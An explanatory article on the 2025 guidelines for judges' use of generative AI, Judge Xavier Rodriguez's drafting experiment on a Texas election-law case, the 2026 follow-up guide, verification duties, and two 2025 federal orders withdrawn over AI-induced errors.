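# Judge Xavier Rodriguez and the 2025 guidelines on AI use by judges and their chambers

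## Who wrote the guidelines, and what authority they have

In February 2025, five American judges and a research professor published a short set of guidelines on how judges use artificial intelligence in their own work. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) is for state and federal judges and their chambers, meaning the law clerks, interns and assistants who work for them. It mainly covers generative AI (GenAI), systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Under the guidelines, judges may use GenAI for a range of research, drafting and office tasks, but the decision should remain the judge's and a human should check the output. In August 2026, five of the six published a longer guide on the same subject.

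### The authors

Xavier Rodriguez, fourth in the alphabetical list of authors, is a federal trial judge. President George W. Bush appointed him to the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, and he has sat in San Antonio since August 2003. Most federal cases start in district courts, where judges supervise the exchange of evidence, hold trials and decide the facts when there is no jury. *U.S. District Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, published by the court, also lists him as chair of the court's IT committee, editor of the handbook *Essentials of E-Discovery* and adjunct professor at St. Mary's University School of Law, where he teaches e-discovery. E-discovery is the handling of electronic evidence, mainly searching through the emails and files that each side in a lawsuit must hand to the other.

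Rodriguez's interest in the subject goes back to a case from around 2001, when he was still a lawyer. His client was sure that an email proved the other side had consented to a deal worth several million dollars, but nobody could find it, Rodriguez told Smith in *Responsibly Diving into Generative AI with Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, an interview for the e-discovery company Everlaw. Two decades later, the president of the State Bar of Texas asked him to join the bar's AI task force. The task force moved slowly, which frustrated him, and he turned his own notes into an article on AI and legal practice for The Sedona Conference Journal, where the 2025 guidelines later appeared. By the time of the interview, he openly advocated using AI. He let his students use it to write first drafts of their assignments, which they were to strengthen with cases from the course, and he advised fellow judges against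 banning it in court filings.

The other five held these posts in February 2025:

- Herbert B. Dixon Jr. was a senior judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, which means a retired judge who still hears cases. His term ran to 31 October 2025, and he applied for another, according to the D.C. Bar's *Comment on Qualifications of Superior Court Judge Herbert B. Dixon Jr* (2025).
- Allison H. Goddard was, and remains, a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of California. Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal trial courts, including settlement talks.
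- Maura R. Grossman was a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo and an adjunct professor at Osgoode Hall Law School, both in Canada. She also serves American courts as a special master, someone whom a judge appoints for a particular task in a case.
- Scott U. Schlegel was, and remains, a judge of Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal. This is a state court, separate from the federal Fifth Circuit that hears appeals from Rodriguez's court.
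- Samuel A. Thumma was a judge of the Arizona Court of Appeals. He left the bench in 2026 and since September has directed the Arizona Supreme Court's Center for Forensics and Artificial Intelligence, according to the American Law Institute's *The Hon. Samuel A. Thumma*.

Only Dixon did not sign the 2026 guide. *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) lists the other five.

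Most of the judges in the group use the tools themselves. Goddard makes case timelines with AI and asks it which questions to put to the parties in technical disputes, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Schlegel searches long case records with it, and Thumma mostly writes articles with it. The guidelines therefore reflect a consensus among people who already thought that a careful judge could use AI. The group does not seem to have included a judge who would rather keep GenAI out of chambers, which is relevant when the six describe a use as acceptable.

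### Why judges wanted a text of their own

Judges were trying AI tools well before they had guidance on how to use them. Rodriguez recalled in the Everlaw interview that he had asked about 200 Texas state judges whether they had tried one, and that roughly three-quarters raised their hands. (He did not ask what they had used it for, so the count is little evidence of how AI affected rulings.) In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed in a published opinion that judges consider consulting language models on the ordinary meaning of words, a proposal that AEI's *The Judiciary and Generative AI* welcomed. Chief Justice John Roberts had sounded more worried in his report for 2023, writing that AI "requires caution and humility" (quoted in Browning (2025), *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"*). Lawyers had a formal ethics opinion on GenAI from July 2024, but Schlegel told the ABA Journal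 that "there was nothing that existed for judges". That is too strong if guidance abroad counts, since the judiciary of England and Wales had issued guidance to its judges in December 2023. He was on firmer ground in saying that a court can sanction a lawyer who files a false citation, whereas a judge's error "becomes the law". Goddard was concerned about the standing orders (general instructions to everyone who appears before a judge) that judges around the country had begun to issue on lawyers' use of AI. She thought that these orders came from fear and would discourage people from learning what the tools could do.

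### Origin and legal status

The guidelines began in the American Bar Association (ABA), a national membership body for lawyers. The ABA's president created its Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence in August 2023 to bring lawyers and judges together on the subject, according to the task force's *Addressing the Legal Challenges of AI* (2024). The six authors wrote the guidelines as members of the task force's Working Group on AI and the Courts.

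The 2025 guidelines came out of the ABA's working group, and The Sedona Conference published them as an article in its journal. Sedona is a nonprofit institute for legal research and education, best known among lawyers for its work on electronic evidence. It has its own working groups, but they did not produce the guidelines. Sedona's *Town Hall on Consensus* partly shows how these groups work, with brainstorming groups and drafting teams that try to reach a common position.

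The guidelines have been wrongly attributed to both the ABA and The Sedona Conference, two well-known institutions that figure in their history. The website Legal.io ran the headline *ABA Issues AI Guidelines for Judiciary, Emphasizing Human Oversight*. When the ABA task force issued its final report in December 2025, LawNext's *AI Has Moved from Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession* (2025) described the guidelines as the task force's own work. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, credited The Sedona Conference. Even Schlegel, one of the six who wrote the guidelines, loosely calls them the "2025 Sedona Conference Guidelines" in *AI in Chambers* (2025).

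The six authors say in the article's first paragraph that the guidelines reflect "the consensus view of these Working Group members only". They add that they are not stating the views of the ABA, its task force or The Sedona Conference. Legal Tech Monitor reported this correctly at the time. ABA policy normally requires a vote of the association's House of Delegates, and the authors do not claim that one took place. The guidelines' authority therefore rests on the authors' experience and on how persuasive readers find their reasons.

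The guidelines also do not bind any court. An article in a law journal is not law, and American judges answer to constitutions, statutes, rules of procedure, the decisions of higher courts and the code of judicial conduct where they sit. But some of the guidelines that say "must" restate duties judges already have. For instance, the guidelines warn that a judge who takes information or advice from an AI tool risks relying on extrajudicial information, which is material from outside the case that the parties have had no chance to answer. Judicial ethics codes restricted this long before chatbots existed, and judges can be penalized for violating those codes.

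A court system can also write its own binding rules. Pennsylvania's policy on GenAI for judges and court staff has been in force since 8 December 2025, according to Pennsylvania Courts' *General Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025).

### What the text contains

The first two of the article's seven pages introduce the authors, and the other five are divided into four parts. In the first, on principles, the authors say that only judges hold judicial authority and that they are responsible for everything issued in their names, and warn against overreliance on AI. The second part covers the tools' capabilities and limits, including what may happen to confidential information in a prompt, how answers vary, and where training data come from. The third lists fourteen potential uses. In the fourth, a single paragraph on implementation, the authors ask for regular updates and repeat that a human has to verify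 the output.

Dixon and colleagues describe the guidelines as general, non-technical advice and say they don't try to be exhaustive. The guidelines are short enough for a judge to read in fifteen minutes, but as a result they give no worked examples and barely explain why AI tools fail as they do.

The guidelines define AI broadly, as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, often by classifying things or predicting outcomes. GenAI is the part of AI that generates new content in response to a prompt. The broader term covers the scoring tools that some courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. These tools may generate no text, and the guidelines urge "great caution" about them. The term also covers ordinary software for scheduling or spelling. Rodriguez had complained to Smith that other judges' orders on AI used the term so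 broadly that it included programs such as Grammarly and the standard legal databases. This breadth is less of a problem in the guidelines, because they specify whether each listed use involves AI, GenAI or both.

### How the tools produce text, and why they invent cases

Schlegel advises judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything. Law clerks are usually recent law graduates who spend a year or two with a judge. They read the briefs (the parties' written arguments), research the law, write memos on the issues and often write the first draft of an opinion, which the judge then revises and signs. Many state judges have no clerks, as Rodriguez pointed out, and this is a large part of GenAI's appeal to them. The comparison describes the judge's responsibility well, since that is the same whoever or whatever wrote the draft, but it is less useful for anticipating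 errors, because a language model produces text differently from a person.

Such a model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers train it on a huge body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusting the settings to bring its predictions closer to the real text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. When someone enters a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model gives "granted" a probability of 50 percent and "denied" 40 percent after the words "the motion to dismiss is", ten runs of the same prompt will probably produce both words. This is why, as Dixon and colleagues note, the same prompt can yield different responses.

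The guidelines also say that GenAI tools do not engage in the traditional reasoning process of a judge and do not exercise judgment or discretion. The first claim is now dated as a description of the technology, since many current systems work through a problem in long intermediate steps, or run searches, before they answer. The legal point doesn't depend on that claim, because the law gives discretion to the person who holds the office, however capable the model is.

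The same procedure produces hallucinations, the plausible but false output that has embarrassed many lawyers. A model that has processed thousands of court opinions reproduces the form of a citation very well, with two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page, a court and a year. If a case appeared many times in the training text, the most likely tokens will tend to spell out its real citation. If the case was rare, or if no case supports the point, some tokens are still more likely than others, and the result is a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. Next-token prediction itself does not check the reference against a database. Training can make the problem worse where it rewards a full answer over an admission of ignorance. Dixon and colleagues wrote that, as of February 2025, no tool they knew of had fully solved the problem.

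Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a partial remedy. The system first searches a chosen set of documents, such as a database of court opinions or the record of one case, for passages relevant to the question. It then adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them, ideally with a link to each. The model no longer has to reconstruct a case from its training, and the reader can check the answer against the passages. Rodriguez told Smith that he hoped for legal tools of this kind because they would make answers easier to verify. These tools still make less conspicuous errors, which a reader won't catch just by checking that a cited case exists. The search may miss the decisive case or return one that a higher court has overruled, and the model may mistake a losing party's argument for the court's holding.

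The wording of the guidelines also fits RAG poorly. Dixon and colleagues accept AI for legal research on condition that the tool "was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities". In a RAG system, the model may well have been trained on the general internet and draw on reputable authorities only when it searches. Read literally, the condition could exclude a sound research tool and could admit a model that was trained on every reported case but answers from its training alone. The five remaining authors use a better criterion in the 2026 guide, where eDiscovery Today reports that they favor tools that restrict the model to retrieved primary sources.

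### Two errors on the user's side

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, as when a judge skims a fluent summary of a deposition and never opens the transcript. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept an answer because it fits what one already believes. For example, a judge who already doubts the plaintiff might check a summary only when it favors her. The two biases can reinforce each other in a chat tool because the wording of the prompt steers the answer. If a judge asks for the weaknesses in the plaintiff's case, the tool will list some.

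Dixon and colleagues treat automation bias as another name for becoming "anchored" to the AI's response. Psychologists usually distinguish the two. Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgment, and it can persist even after someone checks that answer. Checking is much more reliable for finding false statements than for finding a slant, so a judge may confirm every citation in an AI draft and still see the case in the order, and with the emphasis, that the draft gave it.

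The authors recommend that users counter both biases by staying vigilant. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman attribute part of the problem to the software. Using Newsom's opinions as case studies, they argue that interface design shapes how judges deal with what a model produces. That seems right, at least as a supplement to vigilance. A judge with a full docket is more likely to check a summary if the tool makes checking quick by displaying the source passage beside each sentence.

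## Which tasks a judge may give to AI

Dixon and colleagues base the rule that the decision must remain the judge's on a short argument:

1. Judicial authority belongs only to judges.
2. Judicial decisions require judgment and discretion, and GenAI exercises neither.
3. AI may therefore assist a judge but may not decide.

### Whether the argument still holds

The claim about judgment is less convincing now than when it was made. Judgment ordinarily means weighing considerations that point in different directions and settling on an answer one can defend. A 2026 model does something very similar when a user gives it both sides' briefs and asks which is stronger. Some courts already ask for this kind of assessment. In Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), a Washington Post report, the Florida chief judge Christopher Patterson describes asking a tool to analyze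 the law in the parties' pleadings and being told whether it is good law.

Browning puts the claim more strongly, writing that human qualities such as legal reasoning and empathy "can never be replicated by an AI tool". For legal reasoning, at least, that is already hard to defend. Claims of this kind also tend to turn into engineering problems. The starting point of *JUSTICE* (2026), a paper on software that writes court judgments, is that language models cannot replicate a judge's core role because they skip the provisional conclusion that a human judge reaches before writing. The researchers then built a component that produces such a conclusion, and their system outperformed the ones they compared it with. (Writing better judgment documents is some way short of judging well, but the missing step was evidently not out of reach.)

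Discretion, by contrast, is a power that the law gives to judges. A model would not be exercising discretion even if it chose exactly the criminal sentence a wise judge would choose, because the law has not given it that power. The point about discretion is therefore the same as the point about authority.

A model cannot issue a court ruling, however good it is, because it lacks the authority. Private arbitration is different because an arbitrator's power comes mainly from the parties' agreement, so they can agree to a process that relies on AI. The American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* concerns the association's development of its first AI arbitrator. A criminal defendant has made no such agreement, and the court's power over him comes from the state. The same software could therefore be acceptable in arbitration but not in a courtroom.

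Authority alone does not show that the judge has to do the thinking, though. A judge could ask a model who should win, sign the answer unread and still be the only person exercising judicial authority. Ruling that out requires another premise, that the office carries a personal duty to decide. Dixon and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that overreliance on AI undermines the human judgment at the heart of judicial decisions. This duty would apply however good the models became, just as a judge may not let a brilliant law clerk or a retired colleague decide a case. The hard question is then how much help a judge can take before the helper is in effect deciding.

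### The fourteen uses on the 2025 list

The guidelines mostly use examples to show which tasks a judge may give to AI. The table groups the fourteen uses. General conditions apply to all of them, most importantly that a human verifies the output and that confidential information stays out of tools that might expose it.

| Group | Uses on the list | Further limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Legal research | The tool's training must cover a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities, and the user must bear in mind that it can err |
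| Summaries and timelines | Searching and summarizing depositions, exhibits, briefs, motions and pleadings; timelines of events | None |
| Drafting and editing | Routine administrative orders; standard notices and communications; editing and proofreading of draft opinions | Orders must be routine and administrative, and notices standard |
| Checking filings | Finding misstated law or missing authority in what the parties file | The tool assists in the check |
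| Administration | Scheduling; time and workload studies; analysis of operational data; document organization | None |
| Transcription and translation | Real-time transcripts; translation of foreign-language documents | Both must be unofficial or preliminary |
| Public access | Accessibility services, including help for people without a lawyer | None |

Official transcripts need stricter limits than rough ones because an error in an official transcript can remain in the record through an appeal, whereas a rough transcript only helps the judge find a passage during the hearing. Administrative uses, such as workload studies, need little restriction because errors in them do not determine the outcome of a case.

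Summaries are riskier than their place on the list suggests, because a judge who reads one in place of a long deposition sees only what the software selected. Rodriguez gave Wu the example of an age discrimination case in which one party asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. The list allows this as a search of exhibits. But whether a remark appears discriminatory is close to the question before the court, and he might never see a remark that the tool misses. The parties' briefs are a partial safeguard, since each side will normally cite the testimony it relies on.

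The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, which draws on interviews with judges who adopted the tools early, lists chatbots for people without lawyers among the possible benefits. Dixon and colleagues call human verification essential for all AI output in every judicial use. A live chatbot cannot literally meet that condition, because it answers before any court employee can check the answer. A court could test the chatbot in advance and review samples of its answers afterwards, which is probably the most one can ask.

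The 2025 guidelines set out principles and do not list prohibited uses. They call for "great caution" where a judge uses AI to help determine pretrial release, the consequences of a criminal conviction or "other significant events". For these purposes, the guidelines say, it is critically important how the tool's makers trained it and tested it for validity, reliability and bias. A judge may consult a risk score before setting bail under the guidelines, but has to work out alone what great caution requires.

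### What the 2026 guide rules out

The five remaining authors published a more specific guide in August 2026. According to eDiscovery Today, it is based on the ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, a template for the ethics codes that bind judges. The permitted uses largely match the earlier list, with additions such as listing the issues in a case. An appendix covers 19 uses, including converting handwriting to text, and gives the usual type of tool and the main safeguards for each.

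The larger change is a section on "high-risk and generally inappropriate" uses. eDiscovery Today reports five kinds:

- using AI to research parties, witnesses or other facts outside the record
- relying on opaque risk-scoring tools in bail, sentencing and similar decisions
- delegating substantive reasoning, such as weighing evidence or deciding whether a witness is credible
- uploading sealed filings or sensitive information to consumer AI systems that lack adequate protection
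- deploying AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, without consulting the court's IT and security staff

Better technology or procedure could fix three of these problems. Sealed filings are much less of a problem in a secure court system than in a consumer chatbot, a risk score could be open to inspection, and a court's security staff could vet an agent. Outside research and delegated reasoning would remain objectionable with any tool. Outside research takes the judge beyond the evidence the parties have had a chance to answer, and delegated reasoning hands the judge's own job to the AI.

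The ban on outside facts also covers more than web searches. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on using AI to work out what a contract's silence means, distinguishes two questions a judge might ask a model. The first is what a word ordinarily means, which resembles consulting a language reference. The second is what the parties would have wanted on a point their contract does not cover. According to the paper, a judge who privately asks a model the second question is ordering an expert report whose author neither side hired or can question. Even a judge who uploads only the contract, which is already in the record, can receive new evidence about the case this way.

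### Rodriguez's test on a case he had decided

Rodriguez himself has provided the most detailed public test of the line between assistance and decision. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged two dozen provisions of S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. There was no jury, so he had to write the findings of fact, the judge's statement of what the evidence proved. The trial included about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript, according to his article *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), which Goddard and Grossman reviewed before publication.

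Merlin, an e-discovery company, first set up a secure site where his chambers could search about a thousand uploaded documents, including the testimony, exhibits, briefs, both sides' proposed findings and his own earlier orders. The software used retrieval-augmented generation, so its answers linked to the underlying passages.

Rodriguez then compared Merlin with an intern by asking both to summarize how curbside voting works in Texas. Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses. The intern took much longer, but the comparison was uneven because Rodriguez had limited him to one witness on one day of trial. Rodriguez found the intern's summary more focused and better suited to copying into an opinion. He used Merlin's as a starting point for finding evidence.

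The drafting test came after Rodriguez had published his ruling on the same claims, and he kept that ruling out of the uploaded files. The plaintiffs claimed that a canvassing restriction violated the First Amendment. The restriction made it a crime to give or take compensation for certain in-person efforts to win votes in the presence of a mail ballot. Merlin ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. The model first wrote 1,685 summaries covering everything on the site, then used them to write a 12-page response to a request for findings of fact and conclusions of law.

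Two or three of the 12 pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other parts of S.B. 1 and with parties who were not challenging this provision, some of whom had left the case. The draft's discussion of standing (whether a plaintiff has suffered the kind of injury that entitles it to sue) made general statements about "many organizational plaintiffs" without establishing which of them the canvassing restriction had harmed.

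The plaintiffs wanted Rodriguez to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, while the defendants argued for a more lenient one. The draft applied strict scrutiny, as he had. He suspected that it did so because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, which would be a bad reason to choose a legal test. He did not report testing this by removing some of the briefs and running the prompt again. The prompt was also built around the plaintiffs' theory of the case, which might have had the same effect.

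For the second attempt, he dropped the request for legal conclusions and wrote a much longer prompt. It named the plaintiffs and defendants to cover, specified the disputed terms and asked for citations to testimony. The 10-page result impressed him. It reported that one organization had canceled candidate forums and that another had stopped its caravans to the polls, whereas the first draft had mentioned vague "concerns". It also included testimony from a state official, Jonathan White, who said he would need to do more research to know whether a meal or a gift bag counted as compensation.

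Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into the second prompt, and these strongly influenced the output. He asked for factual conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and for examples of witnesses' confusion about its terms. He did not ask for witnesses who had understood the law or for groups that had carried on as before. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a tool will tend to build an argument around whatever conclusion a prompt signals. Rodriguez wanted to test whether GenAI could act as a jury, but a jury has to weigh both sides, and the second prompt mostly tested whether the software could find support for one side, which it did well.

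In February 2026 a federal appeals court reversed Rodriguez's ruling. Judge Edith Jones's opinion in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2026) also discusses White's testimony. Rodriguez had treated the disagreement between White and another official as a sign that the law was unconstitutionally vague, but Jones held that differing views about marginal cases do not prove that. Software can retrieve testimony accurately without settling how much weight it should get. Because the ruling was reversed, an AI draft's agreement with it, on strict scrutiny or any other point, is a poor measure of whether the draft got the law right.

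The experiment is weak evidence about AI in general. It covers one case and one judge, who knew which draft the AI had written and had already made up his mind. He calls the examples in the second draft accurate but gives no count of errors or of important testimony it missed. Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* quotes a later Wall Street Journal report that the AI draft took minutes, while his team had needed weeks for the findings, and that the draft still needed some fact-checking. The model is also old. A current one would probably stray less from the question, so the first draft's failure is a poor guide to what a judge would get today.

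### Drafting a ruling after deciding it

In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez wrote that he "did not (and will not currently)" use GenAI to draft orders or findings that he files. The article cites a press release from August 2025, so he still held this position six months after the guidelines came out. By April 2026 he had changed his position. He told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft the ruling he will issue, but only in areas of law he knows particularly well and after he has decided the outcome.

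It is unclear whether the guidelines allow that. For drafting orders, their list mentions only "routine administrative orders", and for opinions only editing and proofreading. Rodriguez seems to mean more than scheduling orders, since a judge doesn't need to be well versed in an area of law to issue those. A strict reader would infer from the list that substantive rulings should be left to people. But the guidelines also state that they are not exhaustive, and their principles bar AI from replacing judgment, not from writing. I think the permissive reading fits the text better, though it gives a judge little reassurance.

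The 2026 guide does not clearly settle whether AI may write up a ruling that the judge has already decided, even though it appeared four months after Rodriguez had described his practice in public. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, the guide still recommends using AI to draft "routine orders and notices" and warns against delegating substantive reasoning, and writing up a decided ruling falls somewhere between the two.

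The word "routine" is a weak boundary. An order that dismisses a case because the plaintiff missed a deadline may follow a standard form, yet it ends the lawsuit. An extension of time is no longer trivial if the other side opposes it. A judge with more than twenty years on the bench may find many contested motions routine that would be new to a colleague. The risk scales that courts can consult also disagree on drafting. A table from the National Center for State Courts, which the R Street Institute reproduces in *Due Processing*, rates drafting opinions as moderate risk, alongside legal research. But the center's *Guidelines for the Safe and Effective Use of Legal AI* treats any use of AI to draft a substantive opinion as high risk.

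The guidelines' authors can best reply that the sequence of work matters more than what an order is called. Schlegel argues in *The Order of Work* that AI should help with drafting only after the judge has set the direction. He suggests starting with limited matters such as interlocutory rulings, which settle a point without ending the case, and says that current tools are not ready for complex appeals or long records. Interlocutory rulings can be hard-fought, so at least one other author of the guidelines accepts AI drafting beyond routine administration. Judges have also long signed opinions that clerks drafted. Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* gives this reply some support despite its title. It treats a judicial opinion as an exercise of government power and the single judge's signature on it as a convention, and on that view who decided the case matters much more than who wrote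 the opinion.

Rodriguez's practice passes this test, and his expertise makes him more likely to catch a legal mistake in the draft. But deciding and writing are not fully separate, because a judge who writes out the reasons sometimes finds that they do not support the result and changes it. A model given the result in its prompt will usually produce fluent reasons for it anyway, which is the tendency Schlegel warns about. One remedy is to ask the tool for the best case against the draft before signing it. Rodriguez suggests in *Judging AI* that judges could use GenAI to question a finished draft.

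Quebec's courts adopted a stricter rule in 2026. Their judges may use GenAI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft the reasons for a judgment, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). That rule would prohibit what Rodriguez now does. It deprives judges without clerks of a good deal of help, but it is easier to apply than a rule that judges must decide a case before AI drafts the ruling. Under that kind of rule, a judge can start to rely on a draft before fully deciding, and nobody reading the finished ruling could tell.

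## What judges must check, protect and disclose

Dixon and colleagues attach four separate duties to the use of AI: verification, confidentiality, attention to extrajudicial information and, in some courts, disclosure. A judge can meet three of them and still breach the fourth. A judge who decides a case and then has AI write up the ruling must still make sure that the text is accurate and that nothing confidential leaked.

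### The four duties

Verification means a human checks the accuracy of whatever the tool produces. Dixon and colleagues make no exception for easy tasks or good tools. They don't say the human has to be the judge, so a law clerk can do the checking, but a second AI tool can't do it alone. A human must also check the finished document, because an accurate summary can still lead to an inaccurate sentence in an order.

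Users should keep confidential, privileged, health and personally identifiable information out of prompts unless they are "reasonably confident" that the tool will protect it. Dixon and colleagues also tell users to read the terms of service and to consider whether to keep or delete their prompt history, without recommending either. Deleting the history limits what can leak, but keeping it helps a judge find out later how a false statement got into an order.

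The guidelines ask judges only to recognize the risk of extrajudicial information. Ethics codes go further and generally bar judges from investigating the facts of a case on their own, though they may research the law. For example, a judge hearing a car accident case might ask a chatbot how long the yellow light lasts at the intersection, then confirm the answer on the city's website. She would have verified the figure and revealed nothing confidential, but neither driver would have had a chance to challenge it, and she would have gone outside the record twice, first to get the figure and then to check it.

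Disclosure is the weakest of the four. Dixon and colleagues only remind users that local rules may oblige them to disclose their use of AI. Where no such rule exists, the guidelines don't require it. The interim guidance for federal courts suggests that users consider whether to disclose, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Dixon and colleagues connect disclosure with the ban on ex parte communication, which is contact about a case that leaves out one of the parties. The connection is loose, because a note saying that chambers used AI would not give the two drivers the information about the yellow light, which they would need in order to respond.

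### Checking a citation and checking a fact

Dixon and colleagues don't explain what verification consists of. For a legal citation, it takes four checks:

1. The case exists. The names, volume, page, court and year all lead to the same decision in a legal database.
2. The quotation is exact. The words appear in the opinion, and the court wrote them as its own view, not as a report of what one party argued.
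3. The case supports the point. This requires reading enough of it to know what the court decided, on what facts and for which side.
4. The case is still good law. No higher court has reversed or overruled it on this point, and no legislature has changed the rule it applied.

Software can do most of the checking that cited cases exist, and the standard legal databases flag cases that later courts have rejected. Checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for usually takes a person with legal training. A hurried reader is most likely to skip this check, because a real case with a plausible name looks fine.

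A fact from the record needs a similar series:

1. The document exists and belongs to the record of this case.
2. The passage contains what the draft attributes to it, and the right person said it.
3. The passage supports the finding in context. A witness may have taken the statement back an hour later under cross-examination.
4. The evidence still counts. The judge has not excluded it, and the party and the claim it concerns are still in the case.

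These checks test what the draft contains, so they can't reveal testimony that it left out.

Factual errors are also harder for outsiders to catch. Anyone with a legal database can look up a cited case, but checking a fact requires the case file, which often only the parties know well. Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. A false statement about the evidence may therefore survive an appeal when one about the law would not.

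### How chambers can organize the checking

Schlegel's *AI in Chambers*, a guide for judges updated in September 2025, turns the duty into a ten-phase workflow. In the first phase, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does preliminary research and decides the direction of the review, all without GenAI. The tool then writes a neutral memo. Before relying on the tool, Schlegel tests its understanding of the case by asking for the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling and then for the best counterargument. Chambers logs any mistakes so that staff learn where the tool tends to fail. Drafting starts only after these steps. Work on tone follows, then a review in which the AI flags doubtful statements in its own draft, especially authorities that seem "too on-point".

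The human check comes after these steps. Someone runs the draft through a citation checker, such as those in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases, and a person confirms that the record supports every factual assertion. This order is sensible because an AI edit made after the human check could introduce a new error. In the last two phases, chambers reviews its results every month and keeps a library of prompts that worked. The first phase saves no time, but it is probably the most valuable, because a judge who has already read the record has some chance of noticing what a summary omits.

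Schlegel's advice on confidentiality covers filings but not unannounced rulings. He says that sealed or confidential filings should never go to a public AI platform, but that an ordinary paid chatbot may be enough for public filings if the judge turns off the setting that lets the company train on the conversation and never shares links to chats. Some shared ChatGPT conversations had reportedly turned up in Google searches. But in his own drafting prompt, the judge tells the tool whether to grant or deny the request and why. Even if the filings in that case are public, the outcome is not public until the court announces it, so a judge using a consumer account at this stage puts an unannounced ruling on the company's servers.

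The 2026 guide shifts more responsibility from individuals to chambers. As eDiscovery Today summarizes it, chambers should have a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses, a list of approved tools, strict rules on handling data, disclosure requirements, staff training and checklists. The guide also covers contracts with vendors. The 2025 guidelines left each user to judge whether a company's security justified being "reasonably confident", which few law clerks can do. An approved list largely solves this problem because someone with the right expertise can make that judgment once for the whole court. A checklist helps less, because a clerk in a hurry can tick a box without opening the case.

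### Two orders withdrawn on the same day

On 23 July 2025, two federal judges in unrelated cases withdrew rulings full of errors that AI had helped to produce. One was Julien Neals of New Jersey, who had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It included quotations that did not appear in the court decisions it cited. It also said that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. The cited cases were real, so checking only for invented cases would not have caught these errors.

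A defense lawyer pointed out the errors in a letter to the court, though he said his client was not asking Neals to reconsider, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. In August Neals issued a new opinion with the same result. He told the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that chambers had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. He had already banned GenAI for research and drafting, but had told his staff only orally (Neals, 2025). He then put the ban in writing and strengthened the review.

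Neals's written ban is stricter than the 2025 guidelines, which allow AI for legal research. It is also less useful than the other half of his remedy, a review of every draft. The intern had already broken both Neals's rule and the law school's, and a ban does not help a judge detect violations. A review can catch the resulting errors even if the reviewer does not suspect AI.

The other judge was Henry Wingate of Mississippi. He issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, against a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) lists the order's errors in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and listed two defendants in roles in which they had not been sued. It claimed without evidence that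 the law had already led three colleges to cancel programs. It also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law and cited declarations (written statements by witnesses) from four people who appear nowhere in the record. A citation checker would have missed most of these errors because they concern the record.

The state pointed out the errors within two days, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date. Wingate called the mistakes clerical and at first declined to say more, as the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported. In an October 2025 letter, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to synthesize public information on the docket. As in New Jersey, chambers had posted an early draft without the usual review. Wingate called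 this "a lapse in human oversight".

That explains the first order better than the second. The corrected version still cited a 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. Mississippi Today searched for it and could not find it. The court issued the correction after the state had warned it about fabrications, so chambers had every reason to check each line.

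Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and his chambers attaches a Westlaw printout of every case cited. The printouts help because nobody can print a case that does not exist, and the judge gets the real text along with the draft. They would not have caught the four missing witnesses, but attaching the cited pages of the record as well would.

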